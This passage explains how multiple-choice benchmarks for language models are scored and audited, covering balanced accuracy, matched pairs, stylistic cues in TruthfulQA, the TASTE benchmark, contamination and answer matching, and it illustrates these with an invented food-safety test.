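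An uneven answer key causes more trouble than guessing does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all 200 refrigerator items ask whether to discard or keep a food, and that "discard" is the correct answer to 160 of them. A model could then score 80% by answering "discard" to every item.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. The evaluator calculates accuracy separately for the items with each key and averages the two:

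balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "discard" items correct + share of "keep" items correct)

The model that always answers "discard" gets 100% of the first group right and 0% of the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Matched-pair scoring is stricter. The test writer gives each scenario a twin that differs in one fact, chosen so that the correct answer changes, and the model gets a point only if it answers both correctly. In the original rice scenario, the tray rose above 41°F at 11 p.m. In the twin, it rose above 41°F at 5:30 a.m., an hour and a half before the manager arrives, so the four-hour rule doesn't require the staff to throw the rice away. A model that always answers "discard" gets only one scenario in each pair right, so it scores zero. A model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time.

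| How the model answers | Plain accuracy (160 "discard", 40 "keep") | Balanced accuracy | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "discard" | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Says "discard" at random, 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 16% |
| Always correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difference between accuracy and balanced accuracy also matters for models that do better than chance. Two models could each get 170 of the 200 items right. If one gets 136 of the 160 "discard" items and 34 of the 40 "keep" items right, its balanced accuracy is 85%. If the other gets 155 "discard" items and 15 "keep" items right, its balanced accuracy is 67%, and a restaurant that followed its answers would throw away most of the food it could have kept.

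Balanced accuracy counts each "keep" item four times as much as each "discard" item here, so a few badly written "keep" items can noticeably change the result. It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which a health department might not. It is better to write equal numbers of each item from the start, as the refrigerator test's content table specifies. Matched pairs do this automatically, but they double the writing and must be written carefully. If the author changes the food as well as the time within a pair, a wrong answer no longer shows which fact the model overlooked.

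### Leaning towards "yes"

If every item asks "Should the staff throw it away?", an evaluator can't easily distinguish a model that always answers "yes" from one that always chooses the cautious action. Both answer "yes" for the eight-hour rice, which is correct, and "yes" for its twin, where the facts are changed so that the correct answer is "no". Reversing the question to "Should the staff keep the rice?" separates them, because the first model still answers "yes" while the cautious one answers "no". An evaluator who wants to catch both habits therefore needs twins as well as reversed questions, which change only the wording. A model that answers "yes" to both a question and its reverse has contradicted itself, and the evaluator can tell without the answer key.

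The Scrum study includes two examples of items whose answers depend on a single word. One reads, "The Product Backlog might commit to a Product Goal." Scrum's rules require the Product Backlog, a team's list of planned work, to commit to such a goal, so the keyed answer is "false". All three models answered "true" under all three kinds of prompt. Vilar and colleagues suggest that the models recognized the link between the two terms but gave too little weight to "might".

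That explanation is plausible, but the item is a poor test of it. Anything that must happen also might happen, so by strict logic the statement is true. The answer key relies on the everyday implication of "might" that the thing might not happen. A matched item without the word would at least show whether it affects the models' answers.

The second example is fairer. Its statement was that the Product Owner, who manages the backlog, is "the main person responsible" for engaging stakeholders. The keyed answer is again "false", because the 2020 *Scrum Guide* gives that job to the whole team. All three models answered "true", even when prompted to base their answers on the guide. Vilar and colleagues attribute this to years of online advice that treats the Product Owner as the main contact. The models seem to have repeated a common belief instead of the guide's rule, a mistake that real users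 would care about.

In both cases the models accepted a false statement, which is consistent with a bias towards answering "true". But Vilar and colleagues chose these items to illustrate kinds of error, so the two errors don't establish a bias. Measuring one would require comparing how often the models accept false statements with how often they reject true ones, across all 249 true-or-false items.

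### How TruthfulQA came to have two options

TruthfulQA (2021) tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Its 817 questions were originally written for models to answer in their own words. It also has a multiple-choice version, usually with one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, which many evaluators used because it was easier to grade. But many of the wrong answers were paraphrases of one another, written to help with grading free answers, and in a multiple-choice list they became clues to the correct answer.

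In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) credit Turner and Kurzeja with showing two ways to exploit multiple-choice questions. The first is to eliminate any option that would make another option true as well. If one option is that miracles can turn water into wine, and another is that water can be turned into wine, the first can't be the only correct answer. The second is to choose the odd one out. On a question about gazing at one's reflection in a lake, most of the options involve falling in, drowning or some other mishap, and the correct one is that nothing happens.

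Neither trick requires knowing the subject or reading the question. A simple decision tree applied both tricks to each list of options, used whichever left fewer options, and guessed among those. On a sample of 256 questions, it would have scored 79.6% if each trick were applied perfectly, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 80.8% for the best published model result at the time. The 79.6% is probably slightly too high because of a labelling error found later. When a language model eliminated the options without seeing the question, the tree scored 66.6%.

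In January 2025, TruthfulQA added a version with two options per question. Each question has one correct answer and one wrong answer, chosen by hand to reflect the misconception of most interest and to match the correct answer's length and format where possible. With only two options, a model can't guess the answer by picking the odd one out or by eliminating options that paraphrase each other.

They also argued that the old scores were probably sound. Models performed similarly on both versions, and nearly all did slightly better on the new one. If the extra options had been giving away answers, capable models should have done better on the old version.

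This argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers should score 80% on the new version and, without any tricks, about 69% on the old. To reach 80% on the old version too, it would have to get half of the questions it didn't know right, instead of 22%. The comparison could therefore miss quite heavy use of the tricks. The result does count against the worst case, in which models used the tricks as effectively as the decision tree did, since they would then have scored higher on the old version.

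### Six clues in the wording

The new version removed the clues that came from comparing several wrong answers. The remaining two answers could still differ in style, and Namjoo and colleagues checked whether they did. For each of the 1,580 answers in the 790 pairs, they recorded six features:

- whether it opens with a negation such as "no"
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
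- the average length of its words or word pieces
- how varied its vocabulary is

They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to label each answer true or false from these features alone. When they split the data into training and test sets, they kept the two answers to each question together, so the classifier was never tested on one answer after training on the other.

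It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negations was the most useful clue, and without it accuracy fell to 62.5%. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false ones. This is partly due to the subject. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the natural way to begin a true answer to a question about a common misconception.

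The pattern still matters, because a model that had only learned to contradict popular beliefs would look well informed. A test would need matching questions about surprising but true claims to detect such a model.

Some other collections were much worse. Namjoo and colleagues compare them by the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, which is 50% if the features are useless. It was 71.5% for TruthfulQA and 97.3% for the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark of invented answers. In that part, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a program could do very well by picking the shorter answer. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, so it has the same fault. The figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was only 52.5%.

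To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues wrote a program that removes the pair that most reinforces the pattern, retrains the classifier and repeats until the measure drops to 53%. It then restores any pair it can without pushing the measure above 53%. The cleaned set has 476 pairs, on which the classifier is right only 52.2% of the time.

The 14 open-weight models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned set, with a rank correlation of 0.915, so the stylistic clues apparently did not determine the ranking. They may still have raised all the scores, since a boost shared by every model would leave the order unchanged.

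Models can learn the clues when trained on the data. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the full set and on the cleaned one, then tested them on 131 new questions in which the false answer had the style of a true one. A classifier built on a small Llama model was right 26.7% of the time after training on the full set, much worse than guessing, and 45.0% of the time after training on the cleaned set.

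The cleaning also has drawbacks. It discards 40% of the pairs and favours those whose true answer doesn't begin with "no", so the mix of misconceptions may change. It targets only the six features, so other clues may remain. Before the cleaning, a language model trained to pick the right answer without seeing the question reached 83% on the two-option version.

### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

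Two-option items are also useful when a subject has no answer key. It is hard to say whether a research proposal deserves three or four points out of five, but an experienced researcher can often say which of two proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses such comparisons to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

They started with 93 proposals by human researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions could have prompted them. They then added some questions of their own and filtered the list to 45, and the model wrote 135 new proposals for those questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four researchers assessed the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements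 and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers shared one another's preferences only 53% of the time. After the discussions, the figure was 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. Some of the early disagreements came from simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal. An hour's conversation can't settle the others, which were about how well a technique would work or whether importance should count for more than novelty.

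Baig and colleagues then kept only the clearest cases. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark if one researcher had judged both with strong confidence after the discussion and given them scores at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do from the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the keyed researcher's discussion. These scores agreed with the key 77% of the time over 85 pairs, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%, and the weakest about 41%.

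With so few pairs, these scores are imprecise. The 95% margin for a score of 60% is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.10

or ten points either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the pairs as independent. A model that misjudges one popular proposal may lose several pairs at once.

Fable 5 also had the highest score of the 19 models, and the other 18 were all within two standard deviations of chance. If all 19 had guessed at random on each of the 92 pairs, the best score would typically have been close to 60%. One reason to think Fable 5 did better than chance is that its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and rose by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

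The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to chance, but a reader objected in the discussion below the post announcing *TASTE* that the people had been able to talk over their judgements and the models hadn't. One of the benchmark's makers conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may not be enough for a considered opinion.

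Some of the models' mistakes came from the way the items were presented. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, the probability a model gave to its choice moved by as much as 25 percentage points. This order effect is equivalent to a lean towards "yes" in yes-or-no questions. They averaged the results over both orders, which stops the effect from favouring either proposal but doesn't make the model's judgement steadier.

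The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, when chance would give nine. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A model that scores far below chance has usually understood something but applied the wrong standard.

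A larger test would narrow the ten-point margin of error. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real research proposals for SoundnessBench, which tests whether models can tell if a proposed method is sound. That many proposals reduces the margin to three points at most. But Ho and colleagues derived most of the labels from peer reviews, and experts directly judged only 327 of the proposals. Adding more proposals would not make the labels more accurate.

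Models do much better at another part of research, designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Those models could see the result of each experiment before planning the next, whereas on TASTE a model has to choose between two untried plans and is scored only on whether it agrees with a researcher.

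## Shortcuts, leaked questions and badly written questions

A model that chooses "throw it away" for the warm rice gets the point whether it applied the four-hour rule, picked the longest option, or reproduced the answer from a web page in its training data that contained the question. A model that can apply the rule may still lose the point if the question is unclear or two of the options are right.

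### Answering without seeing the question

A shortcut is a cue that lets a model pick the key without the ability the item is meant to test. One way to look for shortcuts is to hide the question and show only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the key from the options alone. If a benchmark had its own training questions, they trained the model on those. Otherwise they split the test questions randomly in half, trained on one half and tested on the other.

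MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and SuperGPQA applies GPQA's approach to 285 graduate subjects. The last column of the table applies the standard correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Expected from guessing | Accuracy from the options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
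| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |

Some of the cues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of a eukaryotic cell are missing from a bacterium. The key lists six structures, while most of the other options list three. Another question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands slowly at a constant temperature. The key is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. It is also the only one of the ten options without a unit, and the trained model chose it without seeing the question. Gemma 3 27B, which was given the question, calculated only the gas's gain, 2.88 J/K, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

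Other cues show up only when many items are examined together. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how much of Wikipedia deals with each option. Among Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, for example, Paris is by far the most prevalent. Always choosing the most prevalent option scored up to 9.0% above guessing, and the pattern held in university exams that had never been published.

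### What separable options prove

Chandak and colleagues showed that a program can tell keys from distractors by their text alone. A better classifier might find more cues, so their figures are minimums in that respect. But as they acknowledge, the figures don't show that a model uses those cues when it can also read the question. Their model learned from thousands of labelled examples, and a model taking the test normally gets no such training. Before that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

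An evaluator also cannot remove the effect of cues by subtracting the options-only score from the full score. Suppose a model gets 170 of the 200 refrigerator items right, and 80 right when it sees only the options. Many of those 80 may be easy items that it would have answered correctly without cues. Cues could therefore explain between 0 and 80 of the 170 correct answers.

A model can also use real knowledge to answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks and read some of the models' reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% of grade-school science questions right this way. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out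 the missing question. When they guessed what an MMLU question was, the guess matched the real question in 77% of the cases where their answer was right and 13% of the cases where it was wrong.

Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. In one of three checks, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger planted obvious clues in the options to see whether the reasoning would mention them. It did, but they still treat the reasoning only as soft evidence of how the model chose its answer.

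*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, uses the same idea. In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also infer from the other three options, which are hard to recycle, that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. BenchMarker counts only the first case as a shortcut. It has three strong models answer from the options alone and guess the question. If the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one, BenchMarker flags the item.

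On TruthfulQA, this reduced the estimated share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The 83% comes from three large models without special training, and apparently from the older version of the test, which had more than two options. It measures something different from the 83% in the table above.

The 6% is probably too low. A model could choose the odd one out first and guess the question afterwards, and guessing it is easy when the options all mention gazing into a lake. So a matching guess shows that the model could reconstruct the question, but not that it used the reconstruction to answer. A model that had memorized the item would also reconstruct the question, and BenchMarker found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The 83% is too high because it counts every correct answer as a shortcut, including those that came from knowledge or luck.

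Training a classifier on the answer options is a good way to compare two drafts of a test, or to judge how much a developer could gain by training on similar questions. BenchMarker's method is better for deciding which items to inspect, because it separates items that models solve by reconstructing the question from items they solve another way.

An evaluator can check whether a model relies on the options when it can see the question by keeping the options the same and changing the question. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes such a test, in which a model rewrites each question so that a different option becomes the only correct one. A tested model that relied on the options would keep giving the old answer. The refrigerator test's matched pairs work the same way, provided both scenarios in a pair have the same options.

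### The 19 writing rules

BenchMarker also checks items against 19 rules for writing exam questions, which Tarrant and colleagues used in 2006 to review nursing exams. They fall into three rough groups:

| Problem | Rules | Example from a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The question is unclear | Ask one focused question; put the whole problem in the stem; leave out irrelevant text; use clear language; avoid vague terms, negative questions and blanks to fill in | "What are social?" |
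| The options give away the key | Make every option fit the stem's grammar; keep the options similar in length; don't repeat the stem's words in the key; avoid logical clues, absolute terms and keys that combine parts of the distractors | "In the morning you return to work, in the evening you?" (key: "leave work") |
| The list of options is faulty | Have exactly one best answer; make all distractors plausible; put numbers in order; avoid "all of the above", "none of the above" and combinations such as "A and B only" | A probability of 1.5, offered as a distractor |

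Balepur and colleagues accept that some tests have good reasons to break a question-writing rule. The rice scenario mentions that the rice looks and smells normal, which is irrelevant under the four-hour rule. A strict judge would object to this detail, but the author included it to see whether it misleads the model.

A language model judges each item against each rule, so the audit depends on how reliable the model's judgements are. Balepur and colleagues compared 23 models with 8,042 human judgements. About half came from an earlier study of student exams, and the researchers made the rest themselves. A second researcher relabelled a sample and agreed more than 80% of the time for each kind of flaw.

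| What the judge looks for | Best judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Agreement from always answering "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 0.61 | 64% |
| Writing errors in AI benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 | 74% |
| Writing errors in student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.33 | 93% |
| Copies of the item online | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 0.44 | 46% |

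The third row compares Gemini with people on ordinary student exams, where writing errors are rare. Gemini's F1 score was only 0.39, which together with the other figures implies that most of the errors it flagged were false alarms. A specialized tool, SAQUET, did better on those exams, with a kappa of 0.48. On AI benchmarks, roughly a third of Gemini's flags were false alarms. For the audit, BenchMarker uses whichever model did best on each rule, which should help somewhat, but its figures are still better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding that a single item is flawed.

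### What the audit found

Balepur and colleagues audited up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. They suspect that more than 90% of the items in seven of these benchmarks break two or more item-writing rules, which educational research treats as unacceptable. Items from real student exams had far fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or models. The most common errors were unclear questions, options that didn't fit the question grammatically, and implausible distractors.

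HellaSwag did worst, with every item breaking at least two rules. This is partly because its stems are unfinished passages, while the rules forbid incomplete sentences and require the stem to state the whole problem. An item could break both rules and still have one clear answer.

Ten models then took all 12 tests. Averaged across benchmarks, they scored 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 84% on the others. Scores were lower on the items with more errors in all 11 benchmarks where a comparison was possible, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't prove that the errors caused the lower scores. The judges are also language models, and they may mark an item as unclear because it is hard for them.

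Items that BenchMarker flagged as having shortcuts were no easier than the rest, with average scores of 73% and 77% respectively. If shallow cues had been inflating scores substantially, the flagged items would probably have had the higher average, although they may differ from the others in many ways.

Removing the questions with shortcuts or online copies left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing those with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the order less. However, Gemini models had judged whether the questions followed 12 of the 19 rules. If a Gemini judge tends to flag questions that Gemini models misread, the remaining questions will favour those models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 was only 0.3 points.

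### Repairs that add new faults

MMLU-Pro shows how a repair can go wrong. To make a harder test than MMLU, it used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. Average accuracy across ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro.

Some of the new distractors were correct answers. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the key is "zero" and an added distractor is "does not change". Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%.

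By a rough calculation, fewer lucky guesses and items with two correct answers could together account for about half of the 16-point drop, even if the test demands no more of the model. After the correction for guessing, a model that scores 79% with four options knows about 72% of the answers. With ten options it should score about 75%, because it has fewer lucky guesses. If a further 12% of the items have two correct answers, and the model chooses the keyed one only half the time when it knows the subject, it loses about four more points. The true share could be quite different, since MMLU-Pro also has some new questions and the judges make mistakes.

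The extra wrong answers in MMLU-Pro also made the correct ones easier to spot. A classifier trained by Chandak and colleagues beat guessing by 14 points on MMLU and by 31 on MMLU-Pro. If one model writes most of the wrong answers, its style can help distinguish them from the correct one.

GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, had a similar problem. The share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with inconsistent grammar rose from 68% to 79%. GoldenSwag was meant to be harder to answer from the options alone. It was harder for models without special training, but a classifier trained on the options scored 93%, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

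Asking a model to rewrite the items doesn't reliably help either. Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA items to rewrite, along with a list of each item's errors. Between 26% and 32% of the rewritten items were free of errors, and more than half contained a new error. Test authors therefore have to check a rewritten item as thoroughly as a new one.

### Leaked questions

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data or in material it can look up. This differs from ordinary learning. A model trained on North Carolina's four-hour rule has learned something useful about food safety, while one trained on the rice item with "C" marked as correct may be able to answer only that item. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes memorization, which usually fails if the wording changes more than slightly, from other kinds of recall.

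Few developers publish everything that their models were trained on. BenchMarker therefore searches the web for each question and its correct answer, and has a model check whether any page contains a nearly exact copy of the question. A page that only contains the relevant fact doesn't count. BenchMarker flagged 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA and 45% of those in MMLU. Many exam questions turned up on flashcard and tutoring sites. About 86% of the questions it flagged were online, but it missed many others that were.

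Finding an item online doesn't show that a particular model trained on it, or that the training helped the model answer it. On MMLU, models averaged 85% on the items found online and 75% on the rest. Across the 12 benchmarks, models scored higher on the items found online in four and slightly lower in the other eight, which gives only weak support to Balepur and colleagues' conclusion that contaminated items tend to raise scores. People may also copy easy questions more often than hard ones, so the gap on MMLU could have another cause.

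Evaluators have three main defences: keeping the items private, renewing them and altering them.

Keeping a question set private prevents it from spreading through flashcard sites, but also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. An evaluator who tests a company's model online still has to send the company the questions, so their privacy depends on what the company does with them.

Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, take the second approach with MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark whose questions can be replaced with newly generated ones. A model can't have memorized questions that didn't exist when its training ended. But scores are hard to compare over time, because a new set may be easier than the last. Running a few older models on each new set would help show whether scores changed because of the questions or the models.

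Altering questions takes less work. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) shuffles the options, pairs the correct answer with one wrong one at a time, or replaces a wrong answer with "none of the above". A question with five options produces 26 variations, and under the strictest score it counts only if the model gets every variation right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least ten points under this rule.

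Requiring all 26 variations to be right is a harsh standard, because a model with an independent 99% chance on each would meet it only 77% of the time. The fall shows that some answers were unstable, which a restaurant would want to know, but it doesn't show that the model had memorized them. These variations also leave the question and correct answer unchanged, so a model that remembered "throw it away" could still choose it. Changing 11 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. is a better defence against memorization because it makes the remembered answer wrong.

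### Replacing the key with "none of the above"

Another alteration replaces the correct answer with "none of the above". In the rice item, this option would replace "throw it away", and the three distractors would stay. A model that has learned the rule should be able to reject all three, but one that has only memorized the link between the rice and "throw it away" will no longer have that answer to choose.

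In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in suitable MMLU questions and tested 28 models. Performance dropped by 30% to 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, fell from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores hardly changed when "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, ran a similar test on 15 models and interpreted the drop in accuracy as a sign of memorization. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on a Spanish university-entrance exam that had never been published. Leaked questions can't explain the second loss, so they probably don't explain most of the first. They could explain some of the difference between the two, though the exams also cover different subjects.

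More recent models do better, at least when the prompt warns them that there might be no valid option. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), the prompt gave this warning, and models lost a point for each wrong choice. When the correct option was removed from questions that each model had consistently answered correctly, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time, GPT-5-mini 12.8% and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because those tests had neither the warning nor the penalty.

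A serious objection to the test is that it changes the task. A model can choose the best of four options just by comparing them, but to reject all four it has to decide that each one is wrong. Chandak and colleagues show that the ability to verify answers is enough for choosing the best option, but not the other way round. Someone who can verify any answer can check each option in turn, while someone who can only pick the best option will pick one even when all are wrong.

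People find the altered task harder too. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students averaged 61.4% normally and 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct. That drop of about a third is much like Gemini 1.5 Pro's, and it doesn't show that the students had memorized the exam. Test-takers may also have learned that this option is seldom right. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, three small models averaged only 17.1% on MMLU when "No Answer" replaced the correct answer, which is worse than guessing.

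Removing the key can also spoil the question. One MMLU item asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The key is "a fetus", and without it "an embryo" looks like a reasonable answer. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out such cases and report that it agreed with people 72.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement, so at least one of these figures is wrong, and it is unclear how well the filter worked.

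They also trained a small Llama model on questions of this type. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions barely changed. The improvement apparently didn't require more knowledge. Part of it came from choosing "none of the above" more often, as shown by the drop in accuracy from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong.

The ability to reject bad options is still worth testing separately. A cook might suggest three ways to save the rice, all of them unsafe, and the model should say so. The refrigerator test could include "none of these" in some items and make it correct as often as any other option, with results for those items reported separately.

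### Repairing a refrigerator item

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger show how removing one cue can change a model's choice. One science question was which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, and this was the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

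This invented refrigerator item has a similar fault:

> A refrigerator at a restaurant in Iowa failed overnight. A probe in a pan of cooked rice shows that the rice rose above 41°F (5°C) at 1 a.m. and stayed above it until the manager arrived at 7 a.m.
>
> What should the staff do with the rice?
>
> - A. Serve it
> - B. Chill it
> - C. Throw it away, because it has been too warm for more than four hours and reheating it will not make it safe
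> - D. Reheat it

The key is by far the longest option, which often happens when an author takes care to make the key precise. It is also the only option that gives a reason, and it includes an argument against option D. Worse, the reason contains the rule and the result of the calculation, so even a model that reads the scenario has little left to work out.

Shortening the key to "Throw it away" would fix most of this, but it would still be the only option that doesn't save the rice. The author therefore rewrites all four:

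> - A. Keep and use the whole pan
> - B. Keep what still smells normal
> - C. Throw away the whole pan
> - D. Throw away the top layer

Each option now has five or six words. Two involve keeping rice, and two involve throwing some away. Option B represents the belief that you can tell whether food is safe by its smell, and option D represents the belief that only the warmest part is dangerous.

"Throw away the whole pan" may still sound like the answer to a food-safety question, so the question writer adds a twin with the same four options in the same order. In the twin, the rice rises above 41°F at 5:30 a.m., which makes A the correct answer. A model given only the options cannot tell the twins apart. If it always gives the same answer to the same list, it gets no points under matched-pair scoring, whatever cue it used.

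## Choosing an answer compared with producing one

Even the repaired rice item shows the model the right answer, which a real manager won't do. A score on the refrigerator test is therefore evidence about real advice only if a model that can choose "throw away the whole pan" would also suggest it without being shown it.

### Two different tasks

Chandak and colleagues define the two tasks using sets. Let *Q* be a question and *A* the set of all its correct answers. For the rice question, *A* contains "Throw it away", "Bin it" and every other wording of the same advice.

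- To produce an answer, the model receives *Q* and writes a response *R*, which is correct if *R* belongs to *A*.
- To choose an answer, the model receives *Q*, one correct answer *a* from *A*, and several wrong answers from outside *A*. It is correct only if it returns *a*.

If a question has only one correct answer, apart from differences in wording, a model that can produce that answer can also choose it from a list of options by looking for the match. A model that can only recognize the answer can produce it only by trying one possible text after another. The list also helps in smaller ways, by showing what kind of answer is expected and giving the model wrong answers to rule out.

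In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 2,576 medical questions with and without answer options. Every model scored lower without them, by roughly 24 to 40 points. Lucky guesses explain only part of that drop, since correcting for guessing lowers a score of 80% on four-option questions by about seven points. The options also made small models look better than they were. In pairs of models from the same company, the larger model led by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without.

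A model can lose the ability to produce an answer but still recognize it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested models before and after pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs fewer resources to run. Models lost 21% of the accuracy they could lose when they wrote free answers, and 5% when a program scored the listed options. Using wrong options spelled much like the correct one hardly changed the result.

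Producing an answer is easier than choosing one when many answers are correct. Almost anyone can name a food that the four-hour rule covers, but picking the one covered food from a list of four obscure foods may take an expert. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit, although its exact edge may be hard to draw.

A tempting distractor can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly without it. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) gave five models matched questions about long recordings. In 19% of cases a model succeeded only with options, and in 6% only without them. On one item about the gist of a recording, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when it was listed.

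Sometimes the real task is to choose. Balepur and colleagues cite models that grade other models' answers or rank search results. If a restaurant chain wants a model to check which of two staff notices states the rule correctly, a two-option item is close to the real task.

### Grading free answers against a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching for questions that a model should answer in its own words. The tested model receives only the question. A second model, the matcher, then receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and decides whether the response means the same as the reference. The matcher can recognise that "I'd bin it" means "Throw it away" without working out whether the rice is safe. Chandak and colleagues instruct the matcher to accept a response that is more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" for "dog", and to accept a number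 only if it is within 1% of the reference.

The researchers first tried this on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because a rule-based program can check free-form answers to them. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the problems, and the researchers compared the results of several grading methods with the program's.

| Grading method | Agreement with the program (Scott's π) |
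|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, with no list shown | 0.07 |

Scott's π has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement differently. If *m* is the average of the two graders' pass rates, chance agreement is *m*² + (1 − *m*)². π is therefore lower than kappa when a grader passes too many answers. In an invented example, half of a model's answers are correct, a grader passes 80% of all the answers, and 60% of its verdicts are right. Kappa is then 0.20 and π is 0.12.

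In 85% of the errors in ordinary multiple choice, the model got credit for a problem it couldn't solve without being shown options. Judging the options separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43 because the method often passed problems the model couldn't solve and failed ones it could.

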